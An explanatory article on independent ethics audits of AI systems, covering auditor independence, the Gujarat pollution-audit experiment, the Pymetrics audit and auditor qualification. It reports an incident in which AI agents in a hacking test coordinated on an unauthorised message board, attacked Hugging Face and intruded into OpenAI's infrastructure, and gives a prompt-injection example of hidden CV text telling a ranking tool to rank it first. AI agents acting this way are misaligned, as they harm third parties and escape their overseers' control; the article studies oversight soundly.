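# Independent ethics audits of AI systems under changing standards

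## What an independent ethics audit is

An ethics audit of an AI system is a structured check of whether the system, or the organisation behind it, meets stated ethical principles or norms. The audit is independent when the auditors come from outside the organisation that builds or uses the system. Companies commission such audits to find faults and reassure customers, some laws require them, and researchers and journalists carry out their own uninvited. The practice borrows from financial auditing, workplace safety inspection and the field experiments social scientists use to detect discrimination. People in these fields still mean somewhat different things by "audit".

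*Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI* (Mökander and Floridi, 2021) describes a structured process for assessing whether an entity's behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The auditor identifies the values a system already embodies so that people can discuss them, but isn't expected to settle what is ethical. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) quotes a newer definition from *Auditing AI* (2026), an MIT Press book by researchers writing as the Marquand House Collective, which describes an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to an AI system. The word "claims" is a useful addition because an auditor can check what a company says about its product, such as an advertisement that it is unbiased.

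In an invented but ordinary case, a software company (the vendor) sells a tool that scores and ranks job applications. A supermarket chain (the employer) uses it on 1,000 applications for warehouse work, and its recruiters read only the top 100. The vendor's website promises that the tool treats applicants fairly and that rejected applicants can find out why they were rejected.

An audit of this tool involves an auditor, an auditee, criteria, evidence and an opinion. The auditor might be a small firm that the vendor hires. The auditee is the organisation whose system or practices the auditor examines, which here means the vendor, and also the employer if the audit covers how recruiters use the ranking. Criteria are requirements specific enough for the auditor to judge whether they are met. "Two applications that differ only in the applicant's name receive the same score" is a criterion, but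 "fair" is too vague. The auditor gathers evidence from documents, interviews, records and test results, and uses it to reach a finding on each criterion. The auditor then gives an audit opinion, which is the overall conclusion with its limits. For example, the auditor might conclude that the version on sale in March met the criterion on names but failed the one on explanations, and report never having seen the vendor's training data.

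There is some disagreement about how definite that opinion should be. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) holds that an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as pass or fail, because the people who rely on it cannot otherwise act. Mökander and Floridi see the auditor more as a partner in a dialogue who makes sure the right questions come up. An auditor can combine the two views by giving a clear verdict on the name criterion while leaving open whether fairness demands more. Either way, the audit produces information that, as Diakopoulos stresses, somebody else has to understand and use.

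### First, second and third parties

Mökander and Floridi accept an audit by a government body, a contractor or a special unit within the company, so long as it runs independently of the auditee's day-to-day management. Diakopoulos would call a check by the people who built the tool an "evaluation" or "assurance" rather than an audit.

Auditors traditionally classify audits by who conducts them, as *Outsider Oversight* (2022) explains. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own product, as when the vendor's internal audit unit examines the ranking tool. In a second-party audit, the other party to a contract checks the product or hires someone to do so, as when the supermarket chain tests the tool against the terms of purchase before renewing its licence. In a third-party audit, the auditor is not part of the auditee or any of its customers or suppliers, and typically applies existing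 standards. The International Organization for Standardization uses much the same categories. Its draft auditing guidelines, ISO (2025), cover internal audits as first-party and audits of outside suppliers as second-party, and leave third-party certification of management systems to a separate standard.

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, instead counts any contractor of the developer as second-party, including the big accountancy firms, and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. The small firm that the vendor hired is therefore a third party under the conventional usage and a second party under the paper's. The disagreement stems from the auditor's conflict of interest when the auditee pays. The conventional usage fits the standards that professional auditors work to, but it means readers cannot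 tell from the words "third-party" on a report who paid for it.

The term "audit" also conventionally excludes the work of academics, journalists and non-profit groups who examine a system uninvited. *Outsider Oversight* notes this convention but credits these groups with exposing weaknesses in AI systems. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access to the system. In Penn Engineering's *Opening AI’s Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist and co-author of *Auditing AI*, says AI audits typically work from the outside in, without the auditee's consent or cooperation, whereas in financial audits the auditee has to hand over its data. Both kinds of work exist, so saying only that someone "audited" a system doesn't specify which kind they did.

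### Activities that resemble an audit

In *Assessing AI*, a report from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties organisation, Bogen (2025) complains that people often use the terms auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. The techniques do overlap, but their purposes are easier to tell apart, at least for the hiring tool.

A capability test measures how well the tool does its job. The vendor might feed it 500 old applications and find that it mostly picks the same people as experienced recruiters did. That result is not an ethical judgement, and if the recruiters were prejudiced, close agreement with them is a problem. An auditor can use the same test as evidence, but only together with a criterion.

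Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system. A tester might hide white text in a CV that instructs the tool to rank that CV first. Bogen points out that the term covers two different jobs. The first is searching for unforeseen harms, which needs a broad mix of testers working with few restrictions. The second is testing a particular safeguard, which may go better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Unlike a red team, which can stop once it has found a vulnerability, an auditor must also state whether the tool meets the criterion.

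An impact assessment usually starts earlier than an audit. Before the supermarket switches the tool on, its staff write down who the tool could harm, such as older applicants or people with gaps in their work history, and what they intend to do about it. According to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, proposals for such assessments typically have the organisation assess itself, which is one reason the paper keeps them separate from audits. An auditor might check a year later whether the supermarket did what it had written down.

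Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. The certifier normally relies on an audit, but many audits end without a certificate, and a vendor may want an audit purely for its own use. Certificates are renewed periodically because they stay in use after the audit ends.

An ethics committee gives advice. If the vendor is considering scoring applicants' facial expressions in video interviews, the committee can recommend against it on principle, before there is anything to inspect. An auditor, by contrast, needs both a norm and conduct to compare with it.

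Bogen deals with this confusion by placing each exercise on two scales, how specific its questions are and how independent its assessors are. An outside audit against fixed criteria ranks fairly high on both, but Bogen warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry. An auditor whose criterion concerns names will probably not notice that the tool gives lower scores to everyone from one part of town, unless someone working without a checklist has already found the problem.

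### Behaviour, effects and management

Auditors also differ in what they look at. Mökander and Floridi distinguish functionality audits, which examine the rationale behind a decision, from code audits, which review the source code, and impact audits, which investigate the effects of an algorithm's outputs. It is often enough to distinguish more broadly between audits of the system's behaviour, its effects on people, and how the organisation manages it.

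To audit the hiring tool's behaviour, the auditor sends it pairs of applications that differ in one detail and compares the scores. This is quick and doesn't affect real applicants. To audit the tool's effects, the auditor has to find out who got interviews and jobs. The two audits can give different results, because a slight bias in the scores does serious damage if recruiters read only the top hundred applications, but hardly any if they read them all.

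An audit of management examines the organisation, including who approved the last update, whether anyone retested the tool afterwards, and where complaints from rejected applicants go. Good results give some reason to expect that somebody will notice if the next version is unfair, but they do not prove that the present one is fair.

A recent study from Metaxa's laboratory, which Metaxa describes in the Penn Engineering interview, covers both behaviour and effects. To examine behaviour, the researchers asked chatbots about abortion law, collected thousands of answers and compared them with the law in each US state. Average accuracy was about 78 percent, ranging from 99 percent in Vermont to 44 percent in North Dakota, and was generally lower where the law was more restrictive. The researchers then used national pregnancy data to estimate that more than 1.3 million people could be getting incorrect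 information at any given time. This estimate measures effects only loosely, because it counts people whom a wrong answer could mislead. It is harder to determine how many asked a chatbot and acted on the reply.

### Ethics and the law

A legal compliance check takes its criteria from laws and regulations. For Mökander and Floridi, the ethical part concerns what an organisation ought or ought not to do beyond them. Legal and ethics audits often use the same evidence. Where the law forbids racial discrimination in hiring, for example, a comparison of a hiring tool's scores by race is equally useful to the lawyer and the ethics auditor. New York City's Local Law 144 also makes published audits of hiring tools a legal duty.

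An ethics audit can hold a system to standards that the law does not set. Suppose a hiring tool marks down any gap in employment longer than a year. This may well be lawful, depending on the country, but it falls hardest on people who were ill or stayed at home with children, and the vendor has promised fairness. An ethics auditor with a criterion on career breaks could not approve the tool, even if a lawyer could.

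Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, give a real example of lawful conduct that they thought deserved scrutiny. In 2012 some YouTube users put pictures of their cleavage on their videos and marked the videos as responses to popular topical clips. This presumably led the site's recommendation algorithm to offer the videos to people who had just watched the news, which nobody at YouTube had intended. Sandvig and colleagues worried that the pattern could depress political participation, though they admit that they were extrapolating and that nobody had studied the consequences.

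Many of the audits that laws, bills and company promises called for in 2026 focus instead on catastrophic risks from the most capable general models, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons or its developer losing control of it. An auditor who checks whether a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains such models, follows its own safety plan is dealing with an ethical matter, since almost everyone agrees that causing mass death is wrong. But that is only one part of ethics, and a developer could pass such an audit with a model that ranks job applicants by race.

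### Origins

Accounts of AI auditing usually begin with airline bookings. American Airlines and IBM built a computer reservation system called SABRE, which went into service in 1960, and by the mid-1970s travel agents across the United States could book through its terminals. The system also listed rival airlines' flights. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to take the first flight on the screen, so the airline arranged the order in its own favour. *United Air Lines, Inc. v. C.A.B.* (1985), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how a system's owner could add a 30-minute penalty to a competitor's noon flight so that it appeared below the owner's own flight at 12:25. The screen held only eight flights, so a few penalties could push a rival's flight onto the next page. Competing airlines compiled data on these patterns, which Metaxa regards in hindsight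 as one of the earliest known AI audits, although the airlines had a commercial interest in the findings.

In 1982, after complaints from travel agents and airlines had reached Congress, the Justice Department and the Civil Aeronautics Board, then the industry's regulator, began to investigate. American's president, Robert Crandall, did not deny the bias and told Congress, as Sandvig and colleagues recount, that the preferential display was "the competitive raison d'etre" of the system. The Board banned biased displays, and GAO's *Airline Competition* (1986), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, dates the new rules to November 1984. US airlines had sold their stakes in the systems by the time the Department of Transportation issued *Computer Reservations System (CRS) Regulations* (2004), which set the ban to expire that July. The department's later rule, *14 CFR Part 256*, prohibits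 display bias only where it is undisclosed. An auditor with the same evidence from the same screen would thus have reached different legal findings in 1985, in 2005 and under the later rule.

In 2014, Sandvig and colleagues proposed that researchers audit internet platforms. They modeled this on the audit study, which government economists had developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues sketched five designs for auditing algorithms: read the code, ask users what they see, query the platform automatically, use software to run fake accounts, or recruit many people as testers. They doubted that reading the code would reveal much, because no programmer writes an explicit instruction to discriminate illegally, and the harm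 may appear only when the code runs on particular data. They preferred human testers, partly because automated queries and fake accounts risked violating the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

Two years later the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that courts and jails use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published in May 2016, its journalists obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them with later arrests. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45 percent of black defendants (805 of 1,795) had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, criticised the study. In its response, ProPublica repeated that about 60 percent of the people with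 higher-risk labels did reoffend, at the same rate for both groups.

So the tool looks fair when judged by how often its high-risk labels turn out right, but unfair when judged by how often people who don't reoffend get one. This conflict is almost unavoidable because Black defendants in the data reoffended more often than white defendants (51 versus 39 percent). When reoffending rates differ, an imperfect score whose labels are equally reliable for both groups will generally produce a higher false-alarm rate in one of them. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, also found a processing error in the data that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The error changed how often the labels appeared to be right but had little effect on the false-alarm rates, so ProPublica's main finding is more reliable than the 60 percent figure.

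## What makes an auditor independent

Definitions of "third party" differ, so the label is a poor guide to independence. *Outsider Oversight* recommends examining the specific arrangements between the auditor and the audited organization. Five questions reveal most potential problems: who chooses the auditor, who pays, what other business the two share, who sets the scope, and who controls publication.

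The vendor of the hiring tool could influence an audit at any of these points. It could choose an auditor known to be lenient, or tell a strict one that its contract won't be renewed next year. If the auditor's firm also advises the vendor on fairness, the firm could lose that income too, and it may end up auditing its own advice. A vendor that sets the scope can have the audit test how the tool treats applicants' names but not how it treats career breaks. And a vendor that controls publication can keep a failed audit secret.

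### Five kinds of auditor

The answers vary from one contract to the next, but these are typical.

| Auditor | Who chooses | Who pays | Other shared business | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | Auditee | Auditee | Often tax or consulting work | Auditee and firm, within any legal rules | Auditee, unless a law requires publication |
| Non-profit evaluator | Auditee, by invitation | Donors, sometimes the auditee | Needs the auditee's goodwill for future access | Both, by negotiation | Both, by negotiation |
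| University team | Auditee, or the team itself | Research funders or the auditee | Possible grants, data and jobs | Both, or the team if uninvited | The team, if its contract protects it |
| Government body | The law or the body itself | Taxpayers or compulsory fees | Staff may move to or from industry | The law or the body itself | The body, within secrecy rules |
| Journalist or campaign group | Itself | Readers, members or donors | Usually none | Itself | Itself |

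The accounting firm looks the least independent on paper, but it is used to working under conflict-of-interest rules. US law restricts what else an auditor of a company's accounts may sell to that company. Those restrictions don't automatically apply when the firm audits a hiring tool.

A government body does much better, and its usual weakness is limited capacity. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial facial recognition systems, but *Outsider Oversight* recounts that it began measuring differences between demographic groups in 2019, only after outside researchers had published their own audit. The systems turned out to misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. The paper does not report any pressure on NIST to avoid measuring these differences.

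Journalists and campaign groups pass the five tests most easily, but they depend on whatever information they can obtain. A private employer, for instance, would normally have no duty to answer a records request like the one ProPublica used to study COMPAS. Independence from the auditee also doesn't make anyone impartial, as the rival airlines' stake in the SABRE findings shows.

### Whether payment rules out independence

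Many critics hold that an auditor cannot be independent of a company that pays it. Their argument assumes that the auditor wants more work from the client, that the client wants a favourable report and can go elsewhere if it doesn't get one, and that nothing else, such as reputation or fear of punishment, outweighs the resulting pressure. If these assumptions are true, the auditor has good reason to make its findings more favourable than the evidence supports.

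Most commercial audit firms want future work from their clients, but this is less true of a university team doing a single audit. Clients usually want good news, although a vendor who fears a lawsuit may want to hear about faults, at least in private. A client's influence comes more from being able to choose another auditor than from paying for the audit. A restaurant may have to pay for its hygiene inspection, but the fee buys it no influence if it can't dismiss the inspector.

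Only evidence can settle the remaining premise, that nothing outweighs the pressure. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rates and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more where the company-funded agency plausibly had more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also mention a more pessimistic view, from the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. If so, better incentives might not help much. Duflo and colleagues tested whether they do in their own experiment.

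### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The High Court, which set up the scheme, anticipated the conflict of interest. It required auditors to renew their certificates every two years, barred a firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and threatened to disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. These safeguards seem not to have worked. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

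Working with the regulator, Duflo and colleagues studied all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges visited unannounced, typically about ten days later, to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's figures matched these re-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

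Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors. For particulate matter, an important air pollutant, those auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit. They had placed 73 percent just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it. The re-checks found 59 percent of plants over the limit and only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, about 56 percent of readings were within the limits, and the auditors had falsely reported another 29 percent as compliant.

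The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some auditors evidently still invented figures, since 39 percent of particulate readings under the new rules fell just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks. The improvement is hard to attribute to better auditors, because firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time (nine in the first year, fifteen in the second) were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules. These firms could report truthfully when they had an incentive to, whatever ties they had to their clients, which counts against the pessimistic view.

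Factory managers also cut pollution. About six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It ordered disconnection or threatened closure in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit, so managers of plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because a few very dirty plants under the old rules contribute a lot to it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard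 deviations.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. They changed every part of the reform at once, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had their own effect, though the researchers did not randomise that part. They doubt that the other parts would do much alone. If auditors are paid centrally but not assigned, a plant can still look for a lenient one, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take a higher fee without changing how they work.

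So the experiment supports the critics on the most important practical point, that auditors under ordinary commercial arrangements often give in to the pressure, even with rotation and the threat of disqualification. It gives less support to the claim that payment itself corrupts auditors, because the plants under the old rules also chose their auditors, and almost nobody checked the results.

### What carries over to AI

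An auditor has the same reason to please a client whether auditing waste water or software. Duflo and colleagues believe that this conflict exists in all third-party audit markets, but warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The first difficulty with AI is re-checking the auditor's findings. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team with the same instruments can take it again. Some parts of an AI audit can also be repeated. If an auditor reports that a hiring tool gives equal scores to applications that differ only in the name, another team can run the same pairs, provided the vendor has kept that version of the tool. But if the auditor reports that a developer's managers take safety seriously, there is little to re-measure, so nobody could sensibly pay a bonus for accuracy.

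The markets also differ in size. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and hundreds of fairly similar plants, so random assignment was easy. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and few outsiders know enough to audit them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business.

The regulator also mattered, because it could have a factory's electricity cut off. Without that power, more honest audits would probably have done little for Gujarat's rivers, and many AI audits have no comparable authority behind them. Hiring tools look closer to the Gujarat plants than frontier developers do on all these counts, since there are many vendors, the tests are repeatable, and discrimination in hiring is already illegal.

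### Northeastern University and Pymetrics

The start-up Pymetrics sold employers screening software that scored job applicants on how they played computer games. The company promised that its models met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which the lowest pass rate of any group must be at least 80 percent of the highest. In 2020 it let Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, and his team check its source code against that promise, and it paid for the audit.

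The terms are unusually easy to judge, because Wilson's team put the contract, budget and a lightly redacted final report on its web page, *Algorithm Audits*. Pymetrics paid the university rather than the auditors personally, and paid in full before it saw any findings. The team had considered working for free, but worried that this would set a precedent only well-funded auditors could follow and would leave graduate students unpaid. The contract kept the company's code, data and internal manuals confidential but left the team free to publish its results, including unflattering ones. Pymetrics could read the drafts and had 30 days to fix any problem before the team discussed it in public, but the team kept the final say. The team also refused to tell the company which tests it would run.

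Wilson signed a promise not to work for any competitor of Pymetrics. This protected the company's secrets but did little for the audit's independence, which a promise not to work for Pymetrics would have protected better.

The tool passed. The team tried to get a biased model through the company's checks by feeding in manipulated data, but could not. The team did notice that no technical barrier stopped an employee from releasing a model without checking it for bias, although a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer made this unlikely.

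The audit's weak point is its scope. Before starting, the team agreed not to question the four-fifths rule as a measure of fairness and not to examine combinations of race and sex. It also did not assess whether the games predicted job performance, or audit the company's yearly checks on models already in use. Some of these limits were reasonable, since US regulators had proposed the four-fifths rule themselves and computer scientists are not the right people to judge a psychological test. Still, an employer who hears that Pymetrics passed an independent audit will probably think the result means more than it does.

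*Outsider Oversight* criticizes this in the hiring industry, where companies have used well-executed audits to disguise deeper failures. It is harsher about HireVue, another hiring company, for controlling the publication of an audit by consultants it had hired. In HR Brew's *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022), Ryan Carrier, head of ForHumanity, which had launched a course for AI auditors, dismissed both companies' reports as "a consulting gig". He was objecting to the lack of common standards rather than the money. His criticism seems unfair to Wilson's team, which had a fixed criterion and could publish a failure, although the company had picked the criterion. Questions remain about how hiring tools treat real applicants, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that bias affected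 more than a quarter of Black applicants.

### METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

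METR took no fee, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models. The figure has since come up in the debate over a California bill on approving outside auditors, as in the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. Treating the credits as income is misleading, because the investigators spent them on having AI read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long.

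How the credits were used is a better reason for concern. The investigators did much of the reading with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post of the same title, attributes roughly 5 percent of the incident's activity to that model. The investigators describe their AI assistants as often unreliable. OpenAI also controlled how fast they could work, though it raised their limit tenfold over the three visits.

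METR has no consulting business to protect, but it needs companies to keep giving it access. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues admit to worrying that a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that this worry influenced their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. The footnote shows that the argument against paid auditors also applies to unpaid ones who hope to be invited back.

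OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions that METR had proposed for such cases, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the company's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The dates also excluded the message boards that agents had been using in training since May, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. OpenAI chose the end date because the last significant attack on Hugging Face happened then. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company only found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, so the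 investigation did not cover the week in which it failed to notice.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the investigators' private report had contained over a hundred. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether the company had cut anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that it had not, except where the text noted otherwise. Readers have to trust them on this, but including such a statement is a good practice that other auditors could copy.

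Some readers were dissatisfied, including one who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* and accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then "taking full credit for having an independent investigation". The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the US. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the work more modestly, as a third-party assessment of the model's behaviour. The company also invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps, and on the last visit gave them 1,196 transcripts, compared with about 285 before. Their account of what the agents did looks trustworthy, but they were never in a position to give an opinion on OpenAI.

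### Comparing the remedies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes safeguards for audits of the most capable models. Companies and auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. The paper is vaguer about payment, calling only for urgent exploration of payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR, so they know the problem well but also have an interest in how others solve it.

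Disclosure is the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, and both hard cases show its value. The public knows how Pymetrics paid and what worried METR only because of the posted contract and the footnote. But disclosure doesn't remove the conflict. Readers of the footnote learn that METR's relationships affected some decisions but can't find out which.

Cooling-off periods address the conflict of interest of an auditor who hopes to work for the company or has just left it. They are awkward in a small field because many of the people who understand frontier models learned about them by working for a developer. The case for banning firms from auditing their own advice is stronger, because a firm that designed a vendor's fairness test is unlikely to judge it worthless, and the vendor can get advice from plenty of other firms. Duflo and colleagues note that finance already has rules of this kind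 under the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank Acts. Such a ban doesn't address the conflict of interest created by the audit fee itself.

Paying auditors upfront slightly reduces the fee's influence on them. Credit rating agencies agreed to upfront payment in 2008 under a deal with New York's attorney general, and Wilson's team arrived at the same idea. It protects the current audit, but the auditor may still want to be hired for the next one. Compulsory rotation could weaken that incentive, and three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission argued for it in finance without success. However, auditors in Gujarat filed false reports despite a three-year limit.

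Under pooled funding, all the vendors of a type of product, such as hiring tools, pay into a common fund that pays the auditors. This weakens the tie between a vendor and its auditor, but as long as vendors choose their auditors, a lenient auditor will still get more work. Having a public body assign the auditors removes that advantage, and combining assignment with pooled funding and a fixed fee comes close to what worked in Gujarat. Assignment is also the most demanding option, because the public body needs a list of competent auditors, staff who can resist lobbying, and a way to check the audits afterwards.

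An auditor who is assigned and publicly funded can still end up with a narrow scope or a gagging clause. Pymetrics and METR had to negotiate these points case by case, with quite different results. Standard terms could settle them in advance, for instance by guaranteeing the right to publish, which Wilson's team had, and a statement on redactions, which METR had.

### Should developers choose their own auditors?

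Developers have reasonable arguments for choosing their own auditors. An auditor of a frontier model may see trade secrets and security flaws that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the company wants people it trusts. The company may also know best who has the right skills. A voluntary arrangement can be quick. METR and OpenAI reached their agreement on 29 July, less than two weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and nine OpenAI researchers then talked to the investigators in some depth. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor quoted in *Outsider Oversight*, says no government could evaluate every company itself. In a small market, auditors also risk their reputations if they are caught covering for a client.

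Secrecy is a weaker objection to assigned auditors than it looks. In the AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, Heidy Khlaaf points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about intellectual property. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee, is now chief scientist at the institute, a policy research group. Brundage and colleagues note that companies routinely open their files to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict agreements. An assigned auditor could sign the same agreements, and the developer could still object to a particular person for a stated reason.

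In related work, Duflo and colleagues found some signs that accurate auditors could charge more, even in Gujarat. But reputation wasn't enough to keep audits accurate there, and the researchers don't think it has been enough in American finance, where a few large firms dominate. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* reaches a similar view of early hiring audits, and calls for standards that a regulator enforces.

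Speed and goodwill are the better arguments, at least while audits remain voluntary, because a developer that dislikes the terms can decline to be audited. Once a law requires the audit, developers are much less able to refuse. For hiring tools, assignment from a public list looks workable with existing auditors. For frontier developers, there may be too few qualified auditors for random assignment to make much difference, and a public body with the power to reject a developer's choice may be the most that is practical for now.

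## Who decides that an auditor is qualified

A public body that can reject a developer's choice of auditor needs some way to judge whether an auditor is competent, which is a separate question from whether it is independent. The audit firms in Gujarat knew how to measure pollution but had little incentive to report it honestly. Conversely, a campaign group with no ties to the vendor of a hiring tool may have nobody who can tell a biased score from a statistical accident.

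### The skills an audit needs

Someone on the team must be able to test software and interpret the results. Suppose the auditor checks the hiring tool against the four-fifths rule in a small trial, and 7 of 10 men pass but only 5 of 10 women. The women's pass rate is 71 percent of the men's, which breaks the rule. If one more woman had passed, it would have been 86 percent, which satisfies the rule. Even an honest auditor is not competent if they report either figure without adding that the trial is too small to show whether the tool complies.

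The team also needs legal expertise to know which groups the law protects and what data the team may collect about applicants' race or health. It needs some training in ethics too, because tests can't settle every question. In the COMPAS case, two reasonable measures of fairness led to opposite conclusions, and an auditor unfamiliar with this conflict might have reported only one of them.

Knowledge of the field can also help an auditor spot faults. A recruiter would know that warehouse workers often have a series of short seasonal jobs, so a hiring tool that marks down short jobs will penalise people with ordinary careers. Some faults come to light only when the auditor talks to the people affected. If the application form times out for blind applicants who use screen readers, their applications never reach the tool, so comparing scores will not reveal the problem.

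Hardly anyone has all these skills, so it makes more sense to approve teams than individuals, or at least to check who is on the team for a particular audit.

### Four ways to approve an auditor

| Route | What the approver checks first | Position of auditors without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation | An organisation's competence and impartiality, against a published standard | They can work, unless a law or a customer insists on accreditation |
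| State register | Sometimes only that the auditor has filed the right information and paid | They can't do the work the register covers, if registration is compulsory |
| State licence | Whatever the law lists, usually including competence | They can't do the licensed work |
| Professional membership | A person's exams, experience and conduct | They can often work, but without the title |

The names "register" and "licence" are not very reliable guides to whether a state screens auditors. A state may turn away weak applicants to its register, which is then in effect a licensing scheme, or it may grant a licence to everyone who applies, which does no more than register them.

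The route to qualification most familiar to accountants is membership of a professional body. Members keep their membership when they change jobs, and the body can expel those who break its code. AI auditing has courses and certificates, such as ForHumanity's, but no professional body with comparable standing. In *Going pro* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, considers whether AI assurance (the usual British term for audits and related checks) should become a profession of this kind.

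### Accreditation and ISO/IEC 42006

Suppose the hiring-tool vendor wants a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It hires a certifying body, usually a company, whose auditors examine how the vendor manages its AI. An accreditation body in turn examines the certifying body by reading its files, checking its staff's qualifications and watching some of its auditors at work. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this. Accreditation bodies also assess one another under international agreements, so that a customer in one country can rely on a certificate issued in another.

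The general rules for certifying bodies, ISO/IEC 17021-1, apply to all management systems, including those for food safety and office security. An auditor could meet them without knowing anything about machine learning. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. It covers what a certifier's staff need to know about AI, including the staff who review the audit and decide on the certificate, and how much time an audit should take. Audit time matters because a certifier that competes on price will be tempted to send fewer people for fewer days.

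ISO published 42001 in December 2023, and certifiers were issuing certificates under it well before 42006 existed, so customers can't assume that the certifier behind an early certificate had met the newer requirements. Accreditation is also generally voluntary, and an unaccredited firm can sell its own certificates. Customers therefore need to look for the accreditation body's mark as well as the certifier's.

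Even a complete chain covers only part of an ethics audit, because it vouches for the vendor's management and not for the tool's scores.

### California's register

Two California laws provide for a compulsory register of auditors and an optional designation for specialists. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026).

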